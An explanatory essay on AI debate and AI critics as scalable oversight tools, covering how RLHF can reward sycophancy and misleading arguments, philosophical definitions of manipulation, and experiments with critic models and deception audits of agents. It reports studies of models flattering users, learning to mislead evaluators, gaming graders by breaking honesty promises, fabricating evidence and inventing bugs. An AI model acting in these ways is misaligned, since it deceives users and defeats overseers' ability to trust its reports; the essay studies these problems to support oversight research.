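# Debate between AI critics as a way to expose manipulative AI arguments to human judges

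## Why a person may be unable to check an AI's argument

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed AI debate in 2018 as a way to supervise AI systems whose work people cannot check unaided. One AI gives an answer and argues for it, another attacks the argument, the first replies, and a person who follows the exchange decides which side is right. Debate is part of scalable oversight, a line of research on how to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors. According to *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026), a scalable oversight method has to stay reliable even if the overseer could never have produced the reasoning under review.

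An argument can persuade without being sound. A listener who suspects a human speaker of making such an argument can redo the sum, look up the source or ask a friend who knows the field. These checks become less effective as AI systems improve. A language model draws on far more material than any one person has read, and in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) expect its subtle mistakes, deceptive arguments and selective use of evidence to become harder to spot as its abilities grow. This would be a problem even if AI systems were merely fallible, but it is worse because a standard way of training them rewards being convincing.

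### What training on human ratings rewards

Developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to turn a model that only continues text into an assistant that answers questions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the basic loop: give the model a prompt, rate its responses, and adjust the model to make higher-rated responses more likely. People are too slow to rate every response, so developers collect human judgments of which responses are better and train a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgments. The reward model then does the scoring. Some developers replace the human raters with an AI model, a method called RLAIF, though *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) warns that machine ratings can be brittle.

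Two formulas from Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, make it clear where truth comes into this. Write $r(x,y)$ for the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$. In the most common version, developers fit the reward model so that

$$P(\text{rater prefers } y \text{ to } y') = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

After training, in the idealised case, the model gives response $y$ with a probability proportional to

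$$\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)},$$

where $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is the model before this training and $\beta$ measures how hard the training pushes. Correctness appears in neither formula. It affects the result only so far as raters notice it. Suppose that raters, comparing a correct answer with a slick wrong one, pick the wrong one 73% of the time, which corresponds to a score gap of 1. Suppose too that the model used to give the correct answer four times as often as the wrong one. Training with $\beta = 2$ multiplies the odds of the wrong answer by $e^2$, about 7.4, and the wrong answer now comes out nearly twice as often as the correct one. Nobody in this story set out to deceive anyone, and the raters may have done their best.

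Real reward models have gaps of this kind on some prompts. Shapira and colleagues took questions in which the user expresses a false belief, generated 64 responses that agreed with the belief and 64 that corrected it, and scored them with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts, the agreeing responses scored higher on average. When the researchers picked the top-scoring response out of many, agreement with false beliefs became more common on those prompts and less common on the others.

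This habit of agreeing is called sycophancy. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released a sycophantic update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts and urged them to act impulsively, and OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. Its training had taken account of users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and OpenAI said that these, along with other changes, had weakened the reward signal that was keeping sycophancy in check. Before the release, some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off, but the users who tried the update liked it, and OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reaction.

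An AI could win approval by arguing well for a wrong answer, which is subtler than agreeing with people. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known experiment on this, though it is disputed. Paid evaluators checked a model's answers before and after RLHF, with three minutes for a question about a long passage and ten for a computer program. After RLHF, they approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the answers, depending on the set-up, but the share of correct answers hardly changed. They also approved more of the wrong answers. On the passage questions, the share of wrong answers they approved rose from 47% to 70% when the model was trained with a general-purpose reward model.

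In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examined the code and found that the training had cut the passages so short that in about 86 to 88% of cases the remaining text was not enough to answer the question. The reward model was never given the passage. When they re-ran that one set-up with full passages, a newer base model and a few other changes, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, with no sign that the model was exploiting its scorer. They did not repeat the human study, and they accept that training for human approval creates an incentive to mislead. Still, the original numbers now seem a poor guide to how strong the effect is in ordinary training.

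The correction also suggests where the incentive should bite hardest. A reward model that can see the passage can reward truth, while one that cannot see it has only plausibility to go on, and a person who is judging work beyond their understanding is in much the same position. (This is an inference, and not a secure one: when Chandna and colleagues put the cuts back but kept the newer model, it learned very little of anything, gaming included.)

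A model might also come to aim directly at what its grader rewards. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) looked for this in versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points of a training run that included no safety training. They trained copies of each version on invented documents about what the grader rewards, then gave them a task that the model could finish only by breaking a promise of honesty. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time when its documents described a grader that rewards finishing, and 9% when they described one that rewards honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The grader was automated, so the result bears on human raters only by analogy, but it is worrying that the documents' effect grew over the course of training.

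### The eight-year-old employer

*Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning* (Cotra, 2021) compares people judging an AI to an eight-year-old who inherits a trillion-dollar company and must hire an adult to run it, with no trusted adult to consult and no résumés or references. Some applicants are "Saints", who want to look after the child's interests. Others are "Sycophants", who will do whatever keeps the child happy for now, or "Schemers", who want the company for their own purposes and will behave well until they have it. The child can ask each applicant to explain their plans, but will end up choosing the explanation that sounds best to an eight-year-old. A trial period would help little, because the child would judge it by how happy the applicant made them or by the bank balance, and a Sycophant or a Schemer could satisfy either test.

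In this analogy, the child represents the people who train an AI, and the hiring process represents the training. Cotra reports that more optimistic researchers find the analogy too anthropomorphic, because they expect AI systems to work like tools, without plans of their own. That is a fair objection to the Schemers, but it matters less for checking arguments, because even a tool with no motives can produce an argument in a form that training selected for its effect on the rater.

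Holden Karnofsky, who published Cotra's essay on his blog, extended the story in *High-level hopes for AI alignment* (2022). Perhaps the child could get the applicants to evaluate and criticise one another, so that the child would only have to check some basic facts. Karnofsky calls the AI version of this "AI checks and balances". One AI searches for answers that people rate highly, and another, an auditor, is rewarded for finding compelling arguments that a highly rated answer is misleading. He suggests that an AI could find it harder to learn to deceive such an auditor than to deceive a person, because it would be more like deceiving a copy of itself. He could also point to an early result from 2022, in which an AI's critiques of its own answers helped people rate those answers more accurately.

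### From an accusation to a verdict

Under the proposal, an AI critic reads another AI's answer, points out what is misleading in it, and explains why. The two then debate. The accused AI can reply and the critic can answer the reply, so that the person can test the accusation instead of taking it on trust.

Suppose a driver takes a noisy car to a garage, where a mechanic says that the gearbox is failing and needs replacing. The driver, who knows nothing about gearboxes but has to decide, is the judge. The ground truth is what someone would find by taking the gearbox apart. If the driver has nobody else to ask, this is a consultancy, in which a single expert argues for one answer, right or wrong, and no one opposes it. It becomes a debate if a second mechanic, the critic, argues in front of the driver that the noise comes from a bad bearing in a rear wheel. She points out that the engine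 drives only the front wheels, so the rear ones have no connection to the gearbox, and suggests jacking up a rear wheel, spinning it by hand and listening. Her opponent may answer that both parts are worn, and offer to drain the gearbox oil and look for metal in it. The driver can follow either test without learning to repair anything.

Researchers test debate with questions whose answers they know and the judge does not, and count how often the judge ends up with the right answer. They usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single consultant argues for one answer. In the version that Michael and colleagues introduced, the consultant has to argue for the wrong answer half of the time. They intend this to represent a worst case of RLHF, in which a person hears from one unreliable expert and cannot tell whether to believe it. The judge is sometimes a person and sometimes a weaker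 AI model used in place of one. Using a model is cheaper, but models and people can judge differently, as the title of *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) indicates.

The driver was lucky that an easy test existed. Karnofsky describes a harder case, in which adult A tells the eight-year-old that adult B is deceiving them, and adult B denies it. He calls it "genuinely uncertain" whether the child can work out who is telling the truth, and thinks it depends on the details. Likewise, if AI 2 calls AI 1 deceptive, AI 1 may be deceptive, or AI 2 may have invented the charge. A critic rewarded for compelling accusations is under the same pressure as the model it criticises, so its accusations may also persuade without being sound.

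Debate is meant to make an AI's argument easier to check as the exchange goes on. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) describes the intuition that each debater can focus on a flaw in one part of the opponent's case, then on a smaller part of that, until the remaining disagreement is simple enough for a person to settle directly. This helps the truthful side only if it is "harder to lie than to refute a lie", as Michael and colleagues put it. Bowman (2023), in *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, compares the situation to a criminal trial. People usually find things out by asking someone who sincerely believes what they say, but in court everyone's motives are somewhat suspect, and societies rely on opposing sides there.

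### What the method needs

For an exchange between AIs to expose a manipulative argument to a person, all of the following have to be true.

1. A critic can see the manipulation, which excludes any false argument whose faulty step neither AI is able to find, a case that *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) has to assume away.
2. The critic says so, even if silence, or collusion with the AI it is checking, would pay better.
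3. The critic can show the flaw to the judge, in terms that someone without the critic's knowledge or skill can check.
4. True accusations beat false ones, so that a sound answer survives a dishonest critic as well as a misleading answer falls to an honest one.
5. The judge weighs the exchange without a bias that a debater could exploit, including a bias in how people read true evidence, which, as *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* points out, depends on its framing.
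6. All this survives training, even though *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) expects that debaters will by default learn to exploit the judge unless something restricts them.

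## What makes an argument manipulative

A critic can expose manipulation only if there is some way to distinguish it from ordinary argument. Philosophers have not agreed on a definition, and most of the ones they have proposed are about getting another person to do something, such as by nagging them or making them feel guilty. An AI in a debate needs only a verdict from the judge, so some of these definitions fit it better than others.

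### Definitions from philosophy

Robert Noggle reviews definitions of manipulation in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), which he revised in March 2026. One common idea is that manipulation bypasses a person's reasoning. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define it as hidden influence, meaning that the person is not aware of how it works and could not easily become aware of it. Framing is an example, since some evidence suggests that patients choose an operation more often when they hear that 90% survive it than when they hear that 10% die. But this definition leaves out guilt trips and nagging, which people also call manipulative even though they are hard to miss. Defining manipulation as any influence other than giving reasons is too broad, because it would include dressing up for a job interview.

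Other philosophers treat manipulation as pressure that falls short of coercion, as when a doctor makes it clear that he will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. Such pressure matters less in a debate, where an AI has little to threaten the judge with.

The view of manipulation as trickery fits arguments best. Claudia Mills describes a manipulator as someone who offers "faulty arguments, disguised as sound" and knows that they are faulty. Jason Hanna's test is whether the arguments are actually faulty, whatever the speaker thinks. Moti Gorin and Michael Klenk focus on the method of influence. Gorin calls influence manipulative when it deliberately fails to track reasons, and Klenk when the influencer does not care whether the method reveals any reasons to the other person. A debater could be manipulative in either of these last two senses while defending the correct answer.

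### Definitions for AI systems

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes possible definitions of manipulation in terms of incentives, intent, covertness and harm. A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so raises its reward in training. It has intent if people can understand it as reasoning or planning about how the influence serves some objective, whether or not it has a mind. Influence is covert to the degree that people are unaware of how the system is trying to change them.

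Incentive, intent, harm and covertness are each hard to use in a definition. A system with random settings could manipulate someone by chance, with no incentive, and a system with an incentive may never learn to act on it. Researchers have no agreed way to measure intent in a model, but a definition without intent would include things that a system did once by accident. Harm depends on values that people dispute. Covertness comes closest to being essential. Carroll and colleagues argue that when a person knows about the influence, it is persuasion if they agree to it and coercion if they don't. They leave open what has to be hidden.

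*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) defines AI manipulation as covertly steering someone toward an objective that is hidden from them. This definition suits a chatbot that poses as an impartial adviser. In a debate, however, the judge already knows that each debater is trying to win, so a hidden goal cannot be what makes an argument manipulative. A debater can still hide how it built its argument. For example, it may have invented a quotation, or presented three examples without disclosing that they are the only ones that support its position.

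Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) assesses manipulation without relying on intent. In nine studies with 10,101 participants, the researchers counted manipulative cues in a model's writing and separately measured how much people's beliefs or behaviour changed, compared with people who only read information cards. Separating the means of persuasion from its effect is useful, but neither measure shows whether a change of belief was for the better or the worse.

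### Techniques that work for any conclusion

In *How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?*, Karnofsky (2022) advises an imaginary AI company to guard against "symmetric persuasion techniques", which can persuade people of false claims as easily as true ones. He suggests training human supervisors to resist these techniques and using AI systems to find them.

The idea is easy to put in numbers. Let $p_T$ be the probability that a technique convinces the judge of a claim that is true, and $p_F$ the probability that it convinces the judge of one that is false. If debaters use the technique equally often for both, then

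$$\frac{P(\text{true} \mid \text{convinced})}{P(\text{false} \mid \text{convinced})} = \frac{p_T}{p_F} \cdot \frac{P(\text{true})}{P(\text{false})}.$$

A symmetric technique convinces judges equally often whether the claim is true or false ($p_T = p_F$), so its success is no evidence that the claim is true. Suppose that an invented quotation convinces 60% of judges whichever side uses it, while an invitation to look up a passage convinces 80% when the claim is true and 20% when it is false. If half of all claims are true, then 50% of the claims that win through invented quotations are true, compared with 80% of those that win through looking up the passage.

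Most techniques fall somewhere between legitimate and manipulative, depending on who uses them. If a person would be embarrassed to be wrong, their confident tone is some evidence that they know the subject. Carroll and colleagues suggest that language models may sound authoritative even when they are wrong because the tone wins over human raters. If a model does this, its confident tone is much weaker evidence of knowledge.

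For debate, it makes sense to call an argument manipulative if it influences the judge by means that would work as well for a false conclusion as for a true one (symmetry), and if it hides this (covertness). Symmetry alone would be too broad a definition, because clear headings and good manners also help any conclusion, and they are unobjectionable. The definition doesn't depend on intent, which is convenient because a critic can read an argument but usually can't tell the motive behind it.

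Suppose a mechanic tells a driver that the gearbox is failing. If he misheard the noise, he has made an honest error, and draining the oil to look for metal will correct both him and the driver. If he knows the gearbox is fine, he is lying, which is usually manipulative too, because the driver takes the lie for a report of fact. He could also manipulate the driver without lying, by describing what happened to the last customer who ignored a bad gearbox. If he says "gearbox" because the driver has already guessed it, he is being sycophantic. Sycophancy can support a false claim about as easily as a true one. In work by Cheng and colleagues, cited in *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026), models endorsed either side of a moral conflict, depending on whose perspective they were given. Draining the oil and showing the driver metal in it would be legitimate persuasion,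 and it is much less likely to work if the gearbox is healthy.

### Four hard cases

An argument can manipulate by presenting a misleading selection of true statements. Carroll and colleagues give the example of someone who wants to keep a friend off a plane and describes several real, recent crashes. This can work whether or not the flight is dangerous, because the friend may not think of all the flights that landed. Every argument selects evidence, and a debater is supposed to pick the evidence for its own side, but that doesn't necessarily excuse misleading selection. Noggle answers a similar defence of framing by comparing it to a crowded subway train, where a man is bound to bump into people but may not use this as cover to bump a rival for a job out of the door. Debate does at least make selection less covert, because the judge knows that both sides are doing it and the opponent can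 supply what is missing.

Smokers may learn nothing new from graphic pictures of the damage smoking does, but using these pictures to support a true conclusion is not obviously manipulative. Noggle proposed in 1996 that an emotion is faulty when it does not suit the situation, so fear of a real danger is acceptable. Symmetry gives a similar answer. Pictures of diseased lungs are harder to find for a harmless product, so the appeal has some connection with the truth. A photograph of a crying child beside an argument about tax rates has no such connection, even if the argument's conclusion is true.

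Mills would not call a faulty argument manipulative if the speaker offers it sincerely, without knowing that it is faulty. An isolated slip seems better classed as an error, since it is not what makes the argument convincing. But suppose that training has removed the slips that judges notice and left the ones they miss. Each remaining slip still looks like an honest mistake, and the model may have no plan to mislead anyone, but its arguments now exploit the judge's blind spots. A critic who sees one argument can point out the slip in it, but would need to see many arguments to show the pattern.

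A debater with the correct answer can still be manipulative, for example by inventing a quotation to support it. This fits the combined definition because an invented quotation would have served the wrong answer just as well. It is also manipulation on Massimo Renzo's account, which includes getting people to do what they have reason to do, but for the wrong reason. Whether such manipulation is wrong is a separate question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an interrogator who manipulates a terrorist into revealing where a bomb is. People who supervise AI systems have less room for such exceptions, because if the trick wins, training rewards it, and the model may use it next time for a wrong answer. But if the trick is exposed, a judge who learns that the quotation is fake may well switch to the wrong side.

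### Learning to mislead without instructions

A model can pick up such habits without anyone asking for them. The question-answering figures from the 2024 experiment by Wen and colleagues are in doubt, but its results on programs and its description of how the wrong answers changed are still useful.

Training rewarded programs for passing the two simplest available tests, because evaluators in a pilot study had checked programs with 2.4 simple tests on average. Ten computer science or electronic engineering students then judged programs without knowing whether each was written before or after training, and they earned more for correct judgments. They approved 30% of the wrong programs from before training and 48% of those from after. Carelessness does not explain the increase, since the students spent slightly longer on each program from after training and wrote slightly more tests.

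The wrong programs were harder to read and had fewer of the obvious errors that evaluators looked for first. The students had to rely on their own tests, and some wrong programs passed all of them. As in the third hard case, the remaining errors were the ones that judges miss. On the questions about passages, which 35 freelancers judged, the model invented evidence both before and after training. Before training, the invented evidence was sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical. Afterwards, it included statistics that one evaluator gave as the reason for agreeing. A detector that uses a model's internal activity had caught deliberately planted sabotage almost perfectly in another model, but it did little better than guessing on these models.

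When the researchers rewarded true correctness instead, wrong answers from the models misled people far less often, which suggests that the flawed reward was the cause. However, Chandna and colleagues found that the set-up for the programming task cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited program length, which may itself have encouraged dense code. In *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?*, a version of their critique with a reply from Wen's team, they add that they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect on programs. Wen's team argues that hiding the passages from the reward model realistically represents people who have no time to check long sources. This is a fair description of weak supervision, but it supports a narrower claim than the original one about standard training.

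Later experiments measured misleading language directly. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), RLHF raised the share of responses with the top satisfaction rating to more than 80%. On the Marketplace benchmark, it also produced more empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering, which means misleading people with true statements. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026), researchers rewarded small models only for shifting the belief of a simulated listener. On one test set, a model's fabricated claims rose from about one per game to more than six after 100 training steps. The rate at which the model used false information in training reached 0.73 against a neutral listener and nearly 1 against a stubborn one. Because the listeners were AI models, these results are evidence about what the reward encourages, not about how easily people are fooled.

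### Exposing an error and exposing a manipulation

A critic can show that a statement is false by pointing to the line in the text that contradicts it, or by running the program on an input that breaks it. If an argument is manipulative, the critic has to explain what makes it convincing and why this would work as well for the opposite answer. One way to do this is to build the opposite argument. For example, a list of plane crashes is much less persuasive as an argument against flying when it appears next to an equally true list of car crashes on the road to the airport. Checking individual statements would not reveal the manipulation, because every statement on the list of plane crashes is true.

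People can benefit from having manipulation pointed out to them, as Smith and colleagues found in an experiment with 488 Americans. Participants asked for advice from a chatbot secretly instructed to steer them toward something harmful, such as risky financial decisions. From the third reply onward, about half of them saw flags marking replies as manipulative. Clicking a flag highlighted the manipulative phrase, named the tactic and the hidden incentive, and explained how the tactic might be working on the reader. On a 100-point scale, people without flags moved 15.3 points toward the belief the chatbot was promoting. People with flags moved 3.3 points, or 78% less, even though the flags did not correct the chatbot's claims.

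A critic in a debate would have a harder job because the flags came from the chatbot's own plan, in which it chose a tactic before writing each reply. (Karnofsky had similarly imagined watchdog AIs that could look at the internal states of the systems they watch.) Without the plan, the tactics were hard to identify. Two of the researchers labelled 100 replies by hand and agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.35 to 0.49, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. An AI classifier's agreement with them was close to chance, at 0.01 to 0.11. If researchers who study these tactics cannot reliably agree on which one a reply uses, it is hard to see how a judge could settle a dispute about it between two AIs.

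People who saw flags rated the chatbot and its advice worse on all ten measures, including how capable it was. But the chatbot was manipulative in both groups, so the experiment cannot show whether flags would have turned people against an honest one. A false flag might lower ratings too, which would make accusing an opponent of manipulation a symmetric technique, one that works for honest and dishonest debaters alike.

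Flags would be more useful if they came with something the judge can check, such as the evidence that a misleading selection left out. People also seem readier to argue about substance than about motives. Even when they could see the flags, participants disputed what the chatbot said in 28.4% of their messages and challenged its motives in only 4.6%.

Most experiments on debate measure only how often the judge reaches the correct answer, though one that tests four rhetorical tactics comes closer to measuring manipulation. Under the usual measure, a debate won with an invented quotation is a success if the answer was right. The measure also doesn't distinguish a judge who saw how a misleading argument worked from one who only caught a false statement in it. The second judge could still be misled by an argument made entirely of true statements, such as the list of plane crashes.

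## What an AI critic does and how well early critics worked

An AI critic reads a question and another AI's answer, then writes a critique that identifies a specific flaw and explains why it is a flaw. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) gives an example in which ChatGPT had to write a program that opens only files in a folder called /safedir. ChatGPT's program checked whether the file's full path started with "/safedir". CriticGPT, an AI critic, quoted the line of code with this check, commented that users could get past it "by naming directories similarly", and recommended a safer check.

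A judge who cannot program can still follow this. The path /safedir-old/diary.txt also starts with "/safedir" but is in a different folder, so the program would open a file that it should refuse. Critiques are useful to a judge only when a flaw is easier to confirm than to find. Here, finding the flaw takes some knowledge of how programs handle paths, but confirming it takes a few seconds.

A critic may miss a flaw, or detect that an answer is bad but fail to locate the flaw. It may quote the right line but misdescribe the problem, or give a correct reason that the judge cannot follow. It may also object to something that is fine. In the early experiments, the AI that wrote the answer could not reply to the critic.

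### Summaries written to mislead

Later work on AI critics builds on *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022). The researchers' model summarised one aspect of a text, such as the tension in a short story or the duties of a government ministry. The texts were short stories, Wikipedia articles and web pages, mostly news. People find this task easy, since they need about ten minutes at most to judge a summary and can look everything up in the text. The researchers therefore warn that the results may not carry over to harder tasks.

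Contractors supplied the training data in rounds. They first wrote questions and summaries, which the researchers trained a model to imitate. The contractors then wrote critiques of the model's summaries, starting with the most serious flaw, and later marked which of the model's own critiques were helpful. The researchers trained the final model on all of these tasks together, so the critic had the same knowledge as the summariser. The model learned only by imitation, so its training did not reward it for persuading raters or teach it to bluff or stay silent.

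In the main experiment, contractors looked for as many flaws as they could in a summary and rated it from 1 to 7. Contractors with assistance also saw up to eight critiques from the model, ranked by how helpful the model estimated each one to be, and could adopt and edit them. Each question had three summaries. The model wrote one, and a contractor wrote an honest one and then a misleading one with a flaw that readers would find hard to detect. Six other contractors, none of whom had seen the text before, each judged one summary with or without assistance.

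With assistance, contractors found about 50% more flaws, and the critiques did not noticeably slow them down. They found at least one flaw in 78% of the model's summaries, compared with 54% when they worked alone, and their average rating of these summaries fell from 5.6 to 4.9. Most of the additional flaws were minor, and many were omissions, but assisted contractors also found more flaws they considered major or critical.

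The lower ratings show that the critiques influenced people, but bad critiques might have influenced them too. The researchers made the model produce critiques even when a summary was perfect, and some were poor. For one summary, all five critiques were about the misspelling "principals", and two proposed adding a letter to it.

The misleading summaries provide a better test, because the people who wrote them recorded the planted flaw. Contractors found it 45% of the time with assistance and 27% without. The researchers also checked the other flaws that contractors reported in these summaries, and accepted 71% of the critiques from assisted contractors and 73% of those from unassisted ones. The number of valid critiques per summary rose from 0.62 to 0.96 with assistance. So the contractors don't seem to have adopted whatever the model showed them. Still, they missed more than half of the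 planted flaws, even with the text, the critic and as much time as they wanted.

One of the texts described the duties of Azerbaijan's Ministry of Internal Affairs, which works to prevent crime through its police and staff. In the misleading summary, the ministry's job was to "prevent criminal offenses by the judges and ministry staff". The unassisted contractor complained about omissions but missed this error. The assisted contractor adopted the model's critique that the ministry "is not responsible for preventing criminal offenses by the judges and ministry staff". The critique is correct but gives no reason. It helped because the contractor could compare the sentence with the text. A judge without the text would have had only one AI's claim and another's denial.

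Another misleading summary listed some duties of the Isle of Man Treasury but left out that there were almost 50. Everything in it also appeared in the honest version. Neither contractor noticed the omission, and the assisted one adopted a critique about something else. This is only one case, but it resembles the list of plane crashes in that the critic had no false sentence to quote.

### Recognising a flaw and stating it

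A critic can help a judge only with the flaws it puts into words. Saunders and colleagues tested whether their model could recognise more flaws than it stated. The model could both write critiques and score how likely a summary was to contain a flaw. The researchers compared the two abilities by using each to choose the better of two summaries.

To choose by score, they kept the summary that the model considered less likely to be flawed. To choose by critique, they had the model criticise both summaries, asked a person whether each critique was valid and how severe the flaw was, and kept the summary that came off better. If $Q$ is the average quality of the summaries they kept, then

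$$\text{gap} = Q(\text{chosen by score}) - Q(\text{chosen by critique}).$$

A positive gap means that the score contains information about quality that the critiques leave out. For summaries, the gap was positive and did not shrink as models became larger. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) describes the omitted information as problems that models can detect but "can't or don't articulate".

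The gap between recognising flaws and stating them worried the researchers, because training on the verdicts of a judge who relies on critiques would favour answers whose flaws the critic recognises but does not state. The larger models wrote more helpful critiques of their own summaries, even though those summaries were harder to criticise. But they also got better at recognising flaws, so the gap stayed about the same.

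Some of the gap may have causes other than unstated flaws. Saunders and colleagues suggest that a model might recognise the writing style of a contractor whose summaries tend to be poor. That would help it predict a bad rating, but the style would not be a flaw that anyone could point out. The gap also varied by task. It was positive for a logic puzzle but negative for addition and for multiple-choice questions about a text. A negative gap is possible because choosing by critique includes a check on whether the critique is valid, while scoring does not.

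They also tried a simple form of debate without a person in it. The model had to tell honest summaries from misleading ones, using either its direct score for each summary or its prediction of how helpful its best critique would be. The direct score worked better, no matter how many critiques the model could choose from. The researchers concluded that a debate of one answer and one critique would probably work less well on this task than ordinary ratings. They added that the model may have ranked nitpicks above serious critiques because it had learned to predict helpfulness rather than severity.

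McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) returned to the question in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, training models to tell whether someone had inserted a bug into a program. In the 10% of cases where the largest of these models was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the bug about 54% of the time. So a critic can also state flaws that a model trained to give a yes-or-no answer fails to recognise. McAleese and colleagues concluded that such a model was a poor measure of the flaws a critic can recognise, and left measuring the gap to future work.

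### Real bugs and invented ones

CriticGPT, the critic that found the flaw in the /safedir program, came from the same 2024 study. McAleese and colleagues trained it with RLHF, so it learned from people's ratings of its critiques instead of by imitation. This was difficult because raters often disagreed about which critique of a program was better and could not always tell whether an obscure complaint was true.

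The researchers therefore paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into programs that ChatGPT had written. The contractors described each bug as if they had caught it in a review. They also checked that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts, though the researchers did not enforce this strictly. The contractors then rated several critiques of the altered program, recording whether each mentioned the bug, complained about trivia or invented a problem. Because they knew where the bug was, they could tell which critiques had found it, and they agreed with each other more in their ratings.

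For comparison, other contractors reviewed programs without help. They had a median of five years' Python experience and spent around 50 minutes on each review. CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than they did. Raters who did not know who had written each critique preferred CriticGPT's more than 80% of the time on inserted bugs, and 63% of the time on bugs that ChatGPT had made itself and a person had already caught. The 63% figure is more relevant to ordinary use, because the critic was trained mostly on inserted bugs.

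CriticGPT also found errors outside code. The researchers ran it on ChatGPT training answers that one rater had called flawless, and asked people to recheck those in which it reported a problem. These reviewers lowered the rating substantially in 24% of cases. When second raters checked answers rated flawless without seeing critiques, they gave a similarly poor rating only 6% of the time. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the critic had selected the answers for the assisted review.

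CriticGPT's main weakness was that it complained about trivia and invented bugs much more often than people did. McAleese and colleagues show its comments on a short encryption program. One warns that the program discards a tag that would reveal whether someone had tampered with a message. Another warns that it imports a library under a name that could clash with an older, insecure library. The researchers state that at least one of the comments describes an invented bug, without saying which. A reader who does not know the library will find both equally expert.

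Critics that found more bugs also tended to invent more. The researchers could adjust this balance by generating many critiques of a program and choosing the one with the highest value of

$$R + \lambda n,$$

where $R$ is the reward model's rating of the critique, $n$ is the number of passages it quotes and comments on, and $\lambda$ is a setting that favours longer critiques. A higher $\lambda$ produces critiques that catch more real bugs and contain more false claims. McAleese and colleagues did not know which setting would be best for people who rate answers.

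When contractors edited CriticGPT's draft critiques, the results were about as complete as CriticGPT's own and contained fewer invented bugs, though still more than critiques by people working alone. The contractors often kept or deleted CriticGPT's comments and less often added their own. Other raters preferred the edited critiques to those of unassisted people 60% of the time. OpenAI acknowledges that trainers sometimes label answers wrongly after seeing invented bugs.

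These results concern the quality of critiques, but a judge needs to reach the right verdict. In the experiment closest to adjudication, McAleese and colleagues showed contractors two solutions to a difficult programming problem, one that passed the official tests and one that failed, along with critiques of both. The contractors had 20 minutes to pick the correct solution and could not run the code. The critiques did not help significantly. The researchers suspect that the contest was uneven, because they had sampled many solutions to find suitable pairs but gave the critic only one attempt at each. They also used an early version of the critic, so a better one might have helped more.

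OpenAI has since moved from reviewing short pieces of code to reviewing whole projects. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) presents automatic code review as one of several monitors, including others that watch a model's reasoning and actions. In a talk of the same title, Trębacz (2025) reported that the new reviewer checked every change OpenAI's staff proposed to the company's code, and that over 80% of developers' reactions were positive. The reviewer did much better when it could read the whole project than when it saw only the change.

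ZenML's *Deploying Agentic Code Review at Scale with GPT-5 Codex* (2025), which summarizes OpenAI's account, reports that the reviewer can also run code and handles more than 100,000 changes a day from outside the company. OpenAI tuned it to avoid false alarms, even if it missed some bugs as a result, because developers stop trusting a reviewer that is often wrong. Inside OpenAI, authors changed their code after 52.7% of its comments. This shows that the comments were useful, but it doesn't measure how many bugs the reviewer missed. The same model wrote and reviewed code, so it may well have had the same blind spots in both roles. Trębacz also warned that developers might rely on the reviewer too much, and that models might learn to game its checks.

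### Accusations tied to a record

Bugs are usually honest mistakes, so a critic can report one without accusing anyone of deception. Other critics accuse AI agents of deception when those agents carry out tasks by searching the web, running code or buying things. The software records each step the agent takes, so a critic can compare what the agent reported with what it did.

*AgentDecept* (2026) sets strict rules for accusing an agent of deception. The critic, an AI auditor, must cite evidence from the record for every misleading event. An agent that fails at its task and reports the failure faithfully has not deceived anyone. If an agent runs code at one step, the auditor can treat it as knowing the result only from the next step onwards. The auditor judges what the agent reported and does not try to establish what it intended.

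Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, trained critics to make such accusations. In their set-up, the agent earns a reward for results that look good to someone who sees only part of what it did. The critic reads the full record. It either reports that it found no deception or makes an accusation with three parts: the suspicious behaviour, the evidence for it, and an explanation of how the evidence supports the charge. A separate AI model, whose training does not change, acts as the judge. The critic should score

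- $+c$ for exposing a deception that the record supports;
- $0$ for correctly reporting that there is none;
- $-c$ for an invented or unsupported accusation, or for missing a real deception.

The agent loses reward when the judge upholds an accusation, so it has less to gain from deception. The critic has no reason to accuse an honest agent, provided the judge scores the accusation correctly.

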